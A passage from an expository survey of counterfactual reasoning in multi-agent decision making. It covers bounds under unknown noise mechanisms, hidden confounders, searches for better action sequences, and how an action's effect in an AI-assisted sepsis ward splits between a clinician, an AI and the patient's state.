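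Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the effect of assuming a wrong order in a game whose true mechanism they knew. Six agents move up, down or straight through a layered graph and try to finish evenly spread over three final nodes. The noise behind their moves is monotone in the order up, down, straight. From 500 failed episodes, the researchers selected 854 alternative actions that would each have led to success with probability at least 0.75. They then measured how much of each action's effect passed through other agents, using the true order and several wrong ones.

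Wrong orders could distort the estimates considerably, though reversing the true order did relatively little harm. The formula predicts this, because reading the line from right to left leaves every overlap the same. Small errors in the policies mattered less. The estimates stayed fairly accurate, especially for small effects, when the assumed probability of a random move was off by up to 0.05.

In the sepsis simulator, the researchers knew the transition probabilities and the policies but not the mechanism. They repeated their analysis with five randomly chosen sets of orders, and the main pattern held: the more the clinician trusted the AI, the smaller the part of the AI's effect that passed through the clinician. This is only limited reassurance, because the pattern concerns averages over thousands of actions, in which errors about single cases can cancel out. All the orders they tried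 also assumed monotone noise, so the test does not show whether the results would hold under a mechanism like the coin that works the other way round for B.

### Reporting a range

A reviewer who has no reason to prefer one mechanism can report the whole range of possible answers, which is called partial identification. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives such ranges for a single agent. It treats the noise as a random choice among lookup tables, each listing the next state for every combination of state and action. With two actions and two outcomes, there are four lookup tables, one for each cell of the table above. A causal model assigns a probability to each lookup table, and the paper finds the bounds by searching all the assignments that reproduce the known transition probabilities.

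Done directly, this search soon becomes hopeless, since ten states and two actions already allow $10^{20}$ tables. But Lally and colleagues prove that the answer reduces to a short formula. Let $q$ be the probability of the recorded outcome under the recorded action, and $r$ the probability of the outcome of interest under the alternative. With no assumption about the mechanism, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

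$$\max\Big(0, \frac{r - (1-q)}{q}\Big) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\Big(1, \frac{r}{q}\Big).$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.6 and $r$ is 0.7, which gives 0.5 to 1 as before.

The range depends heavily on how likely the recorded outcome was. If A had failed with probability 0.95, the range for B would be 0.68 to 0.74. If A had failed with probability 0.3, the range would be 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. This is a problem for accident reviews, which often concern outcomes that were unlikely beforehand.

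Wide ranges also compound over an episode. In a grid-navigation task, the average range for a transition was 0.10 wide when moves were fairly predictable and 0.65 wide when they were more random. To narrow the ranges, Lally and colleagues assume counterfactual stability, but only for the recorded transition. They also assume counterfactual monotonicity, which is different from noise monotonicity and requires that observing an outcome never makes it less likely under the alternative action, and that an outcome that was possible but did not occur never becomes more likely.

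For the success rates of 0.4 and 0.7, the two assumptions together narrow the range from 0.5–1 to 0.5–0.7. In the more random grid, stability alone reduced the average width of the bounds only from 0.646 to 0.638, and adding counterfactual monotonicity reduced it to 0.552. These averages leave out transitions that the bounds rule out.

The narrower ranges exclude some mechanisms. Lally and colleagues give a small example in which Gumbel-max raises the probability of an outcome that did not occur from 0.6 to 0.65, which their assumption forbids. The assumption can also exclude noise-monotonic models. In the three-outcome example with the order 1, 2, 3, outcome 2 has a probability of 0.3 under the alternative, but this falls to 0 once outcome 2 has been observed. A reviewer who wants bounds that hold for every mechanism has to use the wider ranges.

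The choice of mechanism also affects which alternative looks best. For 100 recorded episodes in each task, Lally and colleagues compared the best policy according to Gumbel-max with a cautious policy that maximises the worst-case return over all the causal models they allow. In the sepsis simulator, the worst-case return averaged 1,660 for the cautious policy and −85 for the Gumbel-max policy. In the more random grid, the averages were −81 and −230. The cautious policy can't score lower on this measure, because it is chosen to maximise it, but the size of the gaps shows how much a recommendation can depend on an assumption that no data can check.

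### More data and the unknown mechanism

So far, the transition probabilities have been known exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for errors in estimating them. They compute a confidence interval for each transition probability from recorded episodes, then look for the most extreme counterfactual answers over all the probabilities in those intervals and the causal models they allow. In the example, if each success rate could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the lower bound for B with no assumption about the mechanism would fall from 0.5 to 0.36.

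In the more predictable grid, they bounded the return that a better policy would have earned in recorded episodes, and averaged the bounds over 100 episodes:

| Episodes used to estimate the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 |

The true average return of the better policy is 333. With a hundred times as much data, the gap between the bounds shrinks from 215 to 148. Even if the probabilities were known exactly, the gap would still be 138 because the mechanism is unknown.

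Lally and colleagues also counted how many recorded actions would need to have been different to guarantee a given expected return under every model in the range. Gumbel-max often gave a lower number, particularly in the predictable grid and in an aircraft task. A reviewer relying on Gumbel-max might conclude that changing one decision would have been enough, when it would not have been enough under other models with the same probabilities.

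Both papers deal with one agent. In a team, the joint action can replace the single action in the formulas, but the other agents' responses have their own noise terms. If their policies are random, the reviewer needs bounds on how each would have acted in the altered state, and these widen the final range further.

### Hidden common causes

The bounds and the identification theorem both assume that there are no confounders, meaning nothing outside the record influences both an agent's action and what happens next. A clinician may override the AI because the patient looks grey, and nobody records that. As with the drug that doctors gave only to resistant patients, averages from the records are then misleading, so the estimated transition probabilities are wrong before the replay begins. The override is also evidence about the patient's condition, so the reviewer can't infer the noise behind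 the action separately from the noise behind the next state.

Maiti and Bareinboim, in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, build such causes into a model of several agents. An ordinary Markov game resembles an MMDP, except that each agent has its own reward. In a causal Markov game, agent $i$ also has a hidden factor $U_{i,t}$ at each step. With $\mathbf{U}_t$ for the hidden factors of all agents, the equations are

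$$A_{i,t} = f^{A_i}(S_t, U_{i,t}), \qquad Y_{i,t} = f^{Y_i}(S_t, \mathbf{A}_t, \mathbf{U}_t, U^{Y_i}_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = f^{S}(S_t, \mathbf{A}_t, \mathbf{U}_t, U^{S}_{t+1}),$$

where $Y_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward. The hidden factors appear in all three equations, so they can affect the reward and the next state directly as well as through the actions.

The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The police keep arresting two friends and questioning them separately, and each friend either stays silent or betrays the other. Hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect both the friends' instincts and their sentences. The friends always read their circumstances correctly in one environment and always misread them in the other.

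The two environments give identical results when an experimenter chooses for the friends. In both, the standard solution is for each friend to always betray the other, which gives each a payoff of −1.9. If the friends follow their instincts instead, each receives 0 in the first environment and about −2.4 in the second. A friend who follows instinct against an opponent who always betrays gets 0 in one environment and −8.9 in the other.

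Here, watching the agents reveals something that experiments on their actions don't, because forcing an action cuts its link to the hidden circumstances. Maiti and Bareinboim generalize the example by proving that, for any Markov game in which at least one agent has a choice of actions, two causal Markov games match it in every experiment of this kind. In one, agents who follow their instincts do worse than in the ordinary game's Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing strategy alone. In the other, they do better. The gap can be arbitrarily large.

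Their remedy is a counterfactual policy, which takes as input both the state and the action the agent was inclined to take, and may go against that inclination. When the friends who misread their circumstances do the opposite of what they are inclined to do, the payoff rises from −2.4 to 0. If a record of every agent's inclination is available after each step, an algorithm can learn an approximate equilibrium from a finite number of episodes. That number is larger than in the guarantee for ordinary Markov games by a factor equal to the square of the number of joint actions, which is 625 for two agents with five actions each. If the opponent's inclinations stay hidden, the guarantee covers only two players and holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

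A hospital could apply the same idea by asking clinicians to log their intended treatment before they see the AI's suggestion. The logged intention would reflect some of what the clinician noticed but the record left out. However, the model assumes that the agents' hidden factors are independent. This assumption would fail if two clinicians had heard the same remark from a nurse.

Hidden causes of an action are easier to rule out when the agent is a trained network. The network's choice depends only on its inputs and its random numbers, so a hidden cause is unlikely if the log contains all the inputs. An input can still be a hidden cause if the reviewer's record of the state omits it, as when nobody saved a camera image that the agent used.

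### What a simulator can settle

If the episode ran in a simulator, a reviewer with the code, the policies and the saved random numbers can determine what would have happened. In the coin example, the reviewer could read which face of the coin makes B succeed. The data also settle the question if the rules involve no chance, since $q$ is then 1 and the range shrinks to a point. The simulator's probabilities alone are not enough, so Triantafyllou and colleagues had to assume an order for their sepsis simulator.

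An exact answer about a simulated episode need not hold for a real one. Suppose two teams build simulators of the same hospital ward, and both exactly reproduce the survival rates of 0.4 under the first treatment and 0.7 under the second. One team draws a single random number per patient and counts low values as bad luck under either treatment. The other draws a separate number for each treatment. When a patient dies under the first treatment, replays in the first simulator give the second treatment a 0.5 chance of saving the patient, while replays in the other give it 0.7. The hospital's records fit both simulators equally well. The difference comes from a programming choice that the teams may not have thought about, because it has no effect on ordinary simulation runs.

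A simulator's noise mechanism is evidence about the world only if its builders based it on knowledge of how the outcomes come about, such as whether a blockage of the bridge lasts all day. Without that knowledge, the reviewer can run the replay under several mechanisms and compare the results with the bounds. For the two treatments, every mechanism gives the alternative at least an even chance of saving the patient, so the records support that claim, but not the claim that the chance was 70 percent.

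## Which alternative course of action would have turned out better?

So far, the reviewer has started with a particular alternative, such as sending robot 2 over the bridge, but after a long episode it may be unclear which decision to question. If clinicians choose among 25 treatments every four hours for two days, they make 12 decisions, which allow $25^{12}$, or about 60 quadrillion, possible courses of treatment. Tsirtsis (2025), in *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, notes that people reviewing such a sequence tend to focus on a few steps, depending on how recent they are, and may overlook useful ones.

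A computer can search far more alternatives. But if the best sequence it finds differs from the record at all 12 steps, the clinicians learn little about which decisions mattered. The search therefore needs a limit on how far a sequence may depart from what happened.

### At most k changes

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best outcome that the episode could have had if at most $k$ of the recorded actions had been different:

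$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R(s'_t, a'_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[a'_t \neq a_t] \le k.$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded action at step $t$, $a'_t$ and $s'_t$ are the action and state in the replay, and $R$ is the reward. The search returns a rule $\pi$ instead of a fixed list of actions because the record doesn't fully determine the noise, so the same change can lead to different states in different replays. The best next action may depend on the state reached.

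The method first uses the Gumbel-max mechanism to estimate $P_{\tau,t}(s'|s,a)$. This is the probability that step $t$ would have led to state $s'$ if the agent had been in state $s$ and taken action $a$, given what happened at that step in the recorded episode $\tau$. It then works backwards from the end of the episode, a technique called dynamic programming. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ of the $T$ steps, starting from state $s$ with $c$ changes left. Then

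$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{ R(s,a_{T-r}) + \sum_{s'} P_{\tau,T-r}(s'|s,a_{T-r})\,h(s',r-1,c),$$
$$\max_{a \neq a_{T-r}} \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_{\tau,T-r}(s'|s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1) \Big] \Big\}.$$

The upper line repeats the recorded action and keeps all $c$ changes, while the lower line takes the best other action and uses one change. When $c$ is 0, only the upper line applies.

For example, suppose a patient was ill at all three steps of an episode and received no drug. Each step earns 1 if the patient is well, so the recorded total is 0. In the replay, the drug would have cured the patient with probability 0.5 if given at the first step and 0.8 if given at the second. A patient who is well stays well with probability 0.8, with or without the drug.

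At the last step, the value is 1 if the patient is well and 0 if the patient is ill. At the second step, the value is $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$ if the patient is well. If the patient is ill, it is 0.8 when a change is left to give the drug, and 0 otherwise. With one change, giving the drug at the first step has a value of $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$, and waiting has a value of 0.8. With two changes, the best rule is to give the drug at the first step and repeat it only if the patient is still ill, which has a value of $0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.3$.

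The number of calculations is proportional to $n^2mTk$, where $n$ is the number of states, $m$ the number of actions, $T$ the number of steps and $k$ the number of changes. With 20 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and three changes, this is about 240,000, compared with $10^{20}$ possible sequences of actions.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression from 73 patients, who each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the theme of the session, which the therapist chose from 11 options. Changing the theme of up to three sessions would have improved the expected outcome by more than 3 percent for only a fifth of the patients.

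For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5 percent. The suggested changes clustered around three sessions, the earliest of which came when the depression had started to worsen again after a partial recovery. The changes mainly replaced cognitive restructuring, in which patients examine their negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, in which they plan rewarding activities. One of the psychologists behind the original trial found this sensible because restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe, but this is only one expert's opinion of one case. Therapists may also choose themes based on things the severity score leaves out, which would distort the estimated probabilities.

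### When the state is a list of measurements

*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) keeps the limit of $k$ changes but lets the state be a list of real numbers, such as blood pressure and heart rate. Each measurement has its own noise term, and its next value is a prediction plus this noise multiplied by a scale factor. The reviewer can recover the noise exactly by subtracting the prediction from the observed value and dividing by the scale factor, so each alternative sequence has a single outcome. The transition probabilities then determine the answer, but only under this assumption about the noise, which is closely related to noise monotonicity.

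With real-valued measurements, replaying one alternative becomes easier, but finding the best one becomes harder. Dynamic programming saves computation when many action sequences lead to the same state, because it evaluates that state only once, but with real-valued measurements almost every sequence leads to a different state.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof builds on the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, suppose one treatment adds the recovered noise to the state, the other subtracts it, and the outcome is best when the final state is zero. Choosing the best treatments then means choosing which numbers to add and which to subtract so that they cancel out.

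Their solution uses A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of partly completed sequences and scores each by the reward so far plus an estimate of the reward still to come. It always extends the sequence with the highest score. Because the estimates never fall below the true value, the first complete sequence to reach the top of the list is the best one.

The optimistic estimates depend on the assumption of Lipschitz continuity. If two similar patients receive the same treatment and have the same noise, their next states can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between their current states. The best reward still available from two nearby states must therefore be similar. The method computes upper bounds for a few thousand reference states and extends them to other states according to distance.

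They tested this on the records of 15,992 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care data. The actions were 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The outcome was the patient's SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, summed over the whole stay. With 12 steps and three changes, about 3 million alternative sequences are possible, but the search took about as much work as examining 7,355.

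The median improvement was 5 percent. The improvement was at least 15 percent for 176 patients, about 1 percent of the total. In one case, with an improvement of 19.9 percent, the alternative found by the search used more fluid early on and replaced some of the later fluid with vasopressors. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez describe this case as anecdotal and propose that experts examine such patients more closely.

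### Changing doses by small amounts

Counting changes works badly when the action is itself a number. An insulin pump could deliver slightly more or less at every step, and twenty tiny adjustments may be a smaller departure from the record than one large one. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the distance between two sequences by adding up the relative changes:

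$$D = \sum_t \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta}.$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. They first state the problem as finding the smallest $D$ that gives any improvement in total reward. As this is hard to solve directly, they instead train a policy to maximise the expected value of $G' - \lambda D$, where $G'$ is the total reward of the alternative and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the record. They train the policy with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. One trained policy produces alternatives for a whole set of recorded episodes.

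In one example, an hour of insulin doses earned a reward of 12.8 for keeping the patient's glucose near the target range. An alternative sequence of doses earned 13.7. Its distance from the original sequence was 1.13, an average change of about 6 percent per dose over 20 doses. The alternative also followed a clinical rule that fixed the dose whenever glucose fell below a threshold.

The method uses no structural causal model and doesn't infer the noise of the recorded episode. Each alternative starts from the recorded first state but runs with new random events, so it can turn out better through luck. The method is therefore interventional in Pearl's hierarchy, although it is described as counterfactual.

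Dong and colleagues' measure of success adds to this problem. An episode counts as a success if at least one of a fixed number of new runs beats the recorded reward. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the trained policy succeeded for 81 percent of the test episodes, but simply rerunning the original policy succeeded for 61 percent. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by Dong, mentions another limitation. The penalty for distance arrives only at the end of an episode, which may give too little guidance when episodes are long.

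### How would the other agents have responded?

All these searches have a single decision-maker. With several agents, the reviewer also has to decide what the others do after the change. They can repeat their recorded actions, respond according to their existing policies, or choose new policies knowing about the change.

Suppose the two robots return to the river and share their total reward. The bridge is now open but so worn that it can carry only one robot a day. The robot that crosses it earns 10, and a second robot that tries earns 0. Each robot that takes the ford still earns 6. A ferry now runs too, but it sails only with both robots on board, and each then earns 10. A robot that waits for the ferry alone earns 0.

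In the recorded episode, robot 1 stayed at home and robot 2 took the ford, so they earned 6. Robot 2 leaves after robot 1. Its policy is to follow robot 1 to the bridge or the ford, and to take the ford if robot 1 goes anywhere else. The total reward for each alternative action by robot 1 is:

| Robot 1's alternative | Robot 2 repeats its recorded action | Robot 2 follows its existing policy | Robot 2 chooses its best response |
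|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Ford | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Ferry | 6 | 6 | 20 |

If robot 2 repeats its recorded trip to the ford, the bridge is the best choice for robot 1. If robot 2 follows its policy, it goes after robot 1 to the worn bridge and earns nothing, so the ford is best. If robot 2 knows about the change and can choose again, the ferry is best. The rules and rewards are the same in all three columns, and there is no randomness.

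Repeating the other agents' recorded actions gives the right answer only if those agents would not have noticed the change, or would have ignored it. Otherwise, it can produce an episode that makes no sense, such as a robot collecting a parcel that nobody has delivered. Holding the other agents to their recorded actions still helps to separate out the part of an effect that comes from their reactions.

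The limit of $k$ changes applies the same convention to the decision-maker's own later actions. If an early dose had improved the patient's condition, the clinician would probably have reduced the later doses, but the search repeats the recorded doses unless it uses some of its $k$ changes to alter them.

To work out what would have happened in a particular episode, it is natural to assume that agents keep their existing policies, since a trained network that has stopped learning doesn't change its policy during the episode. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume this when they calculate an action's total effect. The assumption also suits the searches above if only one agent's actions can change. The other agents' responses are then part of the environment, and the dynamic programme needs only new counterfactual transition probabilities that include them.

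### Agents who know about the change

Letting agents choose new policies requires a theory of how they choose. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for this, the structural causal game. It is an SCM in which each agent has its own payoff and the equations for the agents' decisions are unspecified until the agents pick their policies. The reviewer then adds an assumption about how they pick, such as that each policy is a best response to the others.

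In this framework, the effect of an intervention depends on when the agents learn about it. Agents keep the policies they have already settled on in a post-policy intervention, but they can adapt to a pre-policy intervention because they know about it beforehand.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who decides whether to go to university and a firm that uses an automated system to choose whom to hire. Half of all workers are hard-working, but the system's only information about a worker is whether they have a degree. If someone forces the worker to go to university after both sides have settled on their policies, the worker's expected payoff is −1.5 or 3.5, depending on which equilibrium they were in.

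Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this before it sets its hiring policy. A degree then carries no information about how hard someone works. The firm's best policy is to offer everyone a job, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. A reviewer who assumed the firm would keep its old hiring policy would miss this response.

The counterfactual calculation still goes through abduction, action and prediction, but the reviewer does the abduction once for every equilibrium that could have produced the record. After the intervention, the reviewer has to work out the agents' best responses again, and there may be several. The result is therefore a set of answers, which the reviewer can report as a range.

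Hammond and colleagues also assume that an agent's random choices under different policies are independent. Abduction therefore reveals nothing about the random choices of an agent that has switched policies, though it still reveals the noise in the environment.

This kind of answer describes what the agents could have achieved if they had known about the change in time to adapt. It suits planners who can brief everyone beforehand, but it is less suitable for judging robot 1's decision, because robot 2 would not have boarded the ferry that day.

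### Changing several agents at once

The best alternative may require more than one agent to change its action. If robot 2 repeats its recorded action, changing only robot 1's action gives at most 16. Sending both robots to the ferry gives 20, but a search with $k = 1$ will never find this alternative. A search that improves one agent at a time will also miss it, since sending only one robot to the ferry does not improve on the recorded 6.

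The computation needed to search over joint changes grows quickly. With $N$ agents, $m$ actions each and $T$ steps, there are $m^{NT}$ joint sequences. In the sepsis example, one decision-maker with 12 steps, 25 actions and up to three changes had about 3 million alternatives. Three such agents with up to three changes in total would have about 99 million. If each agent could change up to three actions, there would be about $3 \times 10^{19}$.

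Dynamic programming also scales poorly with the number of agents, because it has to consider every joint action in every joint state. Three agents with 25 actions each have 15,625 joint actions. If each agent can be in one of 20 positions, the team has 8,000 joint states instead of 20, so the $n^2$ in the formula for the number of calculations rises from 400 to 64 million. A small limit on the total number of changes removes most of the joint actions, but it doesn't reduce the number of states.

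### Better in hindsight

Suppose we run the search on the earlier episode in which the bridge was blocked and robot 1 earned 0. If the search can make one change to robot 1's action, it selects the ford, which would have earned robot 1 6. But robot 1 could not see the blockage when it chose, and the bridge was worth 7 on average, against 6 for the ford, so the bridge was the better choice and robot 1 was unlucky.

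A search for the best alternative always has this advantage over the agent because it uses noise inferred from the whole episode. In hindsight, the robot's best choice is the bridge when the bridge is open and the ford otherwise, which earns $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 = 8.8$ on average. A robot that always takes the bridge earns 7 on average. The search would show an average improvement of 1.8 per episode, although no policy can achieve it without knowing whether the bridge is open.

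Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that actions chosen by an optimal policy may still look suboptimal in retrospect. Their experiments on artificial data fit this. The recorded actions came from an optimal policy that they had altered to act at random 5 percent of the time, and the relative improvement from the search grew as they made the environment more uncertain. They suggest that counterfactual explanations may be more valuable to decision-makers when uncertainty is high. But the bridge example points to another explanation for the larger improvement, that luck affects the outcome more and hindsight can correct for it.

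Hindsight makes large improvements harder to interpret than small ones. The median improvement of 5 percent for the sepsis patients suggests that, if the model is right, changing three treatment decisions would have made little difference for most of them, even with knowledge of what was coming. The 176 patients with improvements of 15 percent or more may have received poor treatment, but they may also have been unlucky, or the model may have fitted them badly. The largest values out of nearly 16,000 tend to include such cases.

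### From single cases to a new policy

Tsirtsis suggests running the search on many patients to find cases a clinician should review. In a fictional scene that opens the thesis, an AI assistant points a doctor to two patients whom earlier steroids might have helped. The doctor finds that both had a history of asthma and decides to give asthma patients steroids early. The two cases are a good reason to investigate, but they give no information about asthma patients who recovered without early steroids or whom steroids would have harmed.

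To justify a new policy, the reviewer has to apply it to every episode, including those that went well. Suppose a robot took the bridge in 100 episodes and found it blocked in 30. Always taking the ford would have gained 6 in each of the 30 blocked episodes and lost 4 in each of the other 70, an average loss of 1 per episode. A reviewer who examined only the failures would have seen only the 30 gains.

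The new policy must also rely only on what the agent can observe when it decides. Suppose it had rained before 40 of the 100 episodes, and the bridge was blocked in 24 of these but in only 6 of the 60 dry ones. If the robot had taken the ford after rain, it would have gained 6 in each of the 24 blocked episodes and lost 4 in each of the other 16. That average gain of 2 per rainy episode would have raised its overall average from 7 to 7.8. The reviewer could have found this rule by looking at what the blocked episodes had in common.

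With 40 rainy episodes, the standard error of the average gain is about 0.8, so chance would seldom produce a gain of 2. This no longer holds if the reviewer tried fifty warning signs and kept the best one. In that case, the reviewer should test the rule on episodes that weren't used to choose it.

The choice of noise mechanism matters much less over many episodes than in a single one, because its effects average out if the model is correct. The case for a new policy therefore depends mainly on the transition probabilities, which hidden common causes can still distort. Testing the new policy is the most direct way to check for this.

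In a team, a trial can give misleading results if it ends before the other agents have adapted. Suppose robot 1 switches to the worn bridge for good. The pair will earn 10 a day while robot 2 keeps following it there, and 16 once robot 2 has learned to take the ford. Sending robot 1 to the ford would look better in a short trial, because the pair would earn 12 a day from the start. But if robot 2 then learns to take the bridge, the pair will also earn 16 a day, and neither robot will have a reason to try the ferry alone.

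## How much of an action's effect passes through other agents?

When robot 1 switched to the worn bridge and robot 2 followed it there, the pair's reward depended on both the bridge and robot 2's reaction. The total counterfactual effect of robot 1's choice combines these two influences in a single number. To explain why a different action would have helped, a reviewer has to separate them.

### A ward with two decision-makers

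Triantafyllou and colleagues study this problem in a simulated ward for sepsis patients, adapted from one that Oberst and Sontag used. The patient's state consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, glucose level and whether the patient has diabetes. In each round, the AI proposes one of the eight possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

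To create disagreement between the two agents, the researchers trained the clinician on the simulator's true probabilities and the AI on a version that overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors. The AI therefore proposes vasopressors less often than the clinician would. In test runs, the two policies had similar rates of bad outcomes, but the clinician's patients tended to go home earlier. A trust parameter $\mu$ sets how readily the clinician accepts the AI's proposals.

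With $y$ for the outcome of the recorded trajectory $\tau$ and $Y_a$ for the outcome under the alternative action $a$, the total counterfactual effect is

$$\text{TCFE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - y.$$

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, then $y$ is 0 after a failed treatment, and the effect is the probability that the alternative would have succeeded. Triantafyllou and colleagues judge success at the round in which the patient died, so an alternative that would only have postponed the death also counts as a success.

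### When the clinician makes the difference

Suppose a patient needs vasopressors, but the AI proposes antibiotics in each of two rounds. The clinician decides without considering the proposals and takes over only when the patient looks critical. The patient looks stable, so the clinician accepts both proposals, and the patient dies.

If the AI had proposed ventilation in the first round, the patient would have become visibly worse. This would have alarmed the clinician, who would have taken over in the second round and given vasopressors, and the patient would have survived. The total counterfactual effect of proposing ventilation is therefore 1, the highest possible value, even though ventilation itself would have harmed the patient and helped only by causing the clinician to take over.

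A hospital that saw only the total effect might retrain the AI to propose ventilation for such patients. This would be a bad idea, particularly if the next clinician reacted differently.

### Three parallel worlds

To measure how much of an effect passes through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of the episode, all with the same noise:

| World | AI, round 1 | AI, round 2 | Clinician, round 2 | Patient |
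|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Antibiotics | Antibiotics | Accepts | Dies |
| Alternative | Ventilation | Antibiotics | Gives vasopressors | Survives |
| Mixed | Antibiotics | Antibiotics | Gives vasopressors | Survives |

In the alternative world, the reviewer changes the action in question and lets everyone respond. The mixed world keeps the recorded action and the AI's recorded later actions, but the clinician acts as they did in the alternative world. The clinician-specific effect is the outcome in the mixed world minus the recorded outcome. Here it is $1 - 0 = 1$ (assuming vasopressors would also have saved the patient in the stable condition), so the clinician's response accounts for the whole effect.

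The same construction works for any group of agents $N$. After the action under review, the agents in $N$ take their actions from the alternative world and all others take theirs from the record. With $Y_{I(N)}$ for the outcome of this mixed world, the agent-specific effect is

$$\text{ASE}^{N} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{I(N)} \mid \tau] - y.$$

The mixed world is a tool for measuring the effect and could never occur on the ward, because in it the clinician reacts to a deterioration that did not happen. It is also hard to infer from data, because it combines reactions from one world with states from another. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, even the average agent-specific effect over many patients is not identifiable without an assumption such as monotone noise.

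### Why following the arrows falls short

Pearl had already proposed path-specific effects for questions of this kind. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to everything it directly influences, and a path-specific effect includes only the influence that travels along chosen arrows. The reviewer blocks the other arrows by keeping the values they carry the same as in the recorded world.

One way to isolate the clinician's part is to switch off the arrow from the AI's proposal to the patient and hold the AI's later proposals at their recorded values. The clinician then sees the proposal of ventilation, but the patient still receives antibiotics. In the example, the clinician ignores proposals, the patient stays stable and nobody takes over. The path-specific effect is 0, even though the clinician's response would have saved the patient, because the proposal triggers that response through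 the patient's condition, along the arrow that the reviewer switched off.

Switching that arrow back on creates the opposite problem. Suppose a clinician accepts every proposal and vasopressors in the first round would have saved the patient. With the arrow on, changing the AI's proposal to vasopressors changes the outcome, so the measure assigns the clinician an effect of 1 even though the clinician would have accepted any proposal. The agent-specific effect is 0 because the mixed world keeps the AI's original proposal, which the clinician accepts as before.

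A path-specific effect compares two worlds, so it cannot represent a case where the clinician responds to the AI's altered later behaviour while the patient receives the AI's recorded treatments. That case requires a third world. Tracing every path separately would not help much, because the number of paths from an action to the outcome can grow exponentially with episode length, and many of them have no clear meaning for a reviewer.

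### Splitting the total effect

An agent-specific effect measures only the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2025) divides the whole effect between the agents and the environment.

Let $Y_I$ be the outcome of the mixed world in which all agents, including the one under review, take their later actions from the alternative world. The total agent-specific effect is $\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - y$. The reverse state-specific effect is $\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau]$. It starts from the alternative world and measures how the outcome changes when the state right after the action goes back to its recorded value but everyone still acts as before. Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels the mixed world and leaves the total:

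$$\text{TCFE} = \text{total agent-specific effect} - \text{reverse state-specific effect}.$$

The paper's main example is a failed treatment in which the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10, and the patient received antibiotics and ventilation. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. The calculation compares the following cases:

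| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | As recorded | 0 |
| Recorded | As after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The total agent-specific effect is 0.374, which is the chance of success if the patient had still received ventilation at step 10 but the AI and the clinician had then acted as they would have after vasopressors. The reverse state-specific effect is $0.374 - 0.82 = -0.446$. Subtracting it from the agent-specific effect gives the total effect of 0.82, so 45.6 percent of the effect passes through the agents' later actions and 54.4 percent through the patient's state.

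The table leaves out a fourth case, in which the patient receives vasopressors at step 10 but all later actions stay as recorded. The resulting change in outcome is the ordinary state-specific effect. This effect and the agents' part generally don't add up to the total effect, because the treatment and the responses to it can interact. For example, vasopressors may fail without the right follow-up, and that same follow-up may fail after ventilation.

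The decomposition assigns this joint part to the environment. A reviewer could equally start from the fourth case and assign it to the agents. If the fourth case had a success probability of 0.2, that reviewer would assign 0.2 to the patient's state and 0.62 to the agents, and the formula for the total would still hold exactly. Pearl's 2001 formula for direct and indirect effects, on which the theorem is modelled, allows the same choice. The 45.6 percent is therefore correct only as a measure of what the agents' responses would have achieved without the new treatment.

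### Dividing the agents' part

The effect of 0.374 still includes the later actions of both the AI and the clinician. Their separate agent-specific effects usually don't add up to the total, because one agent's response may help only if the other responds too. The paper divides the effect between them using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation.

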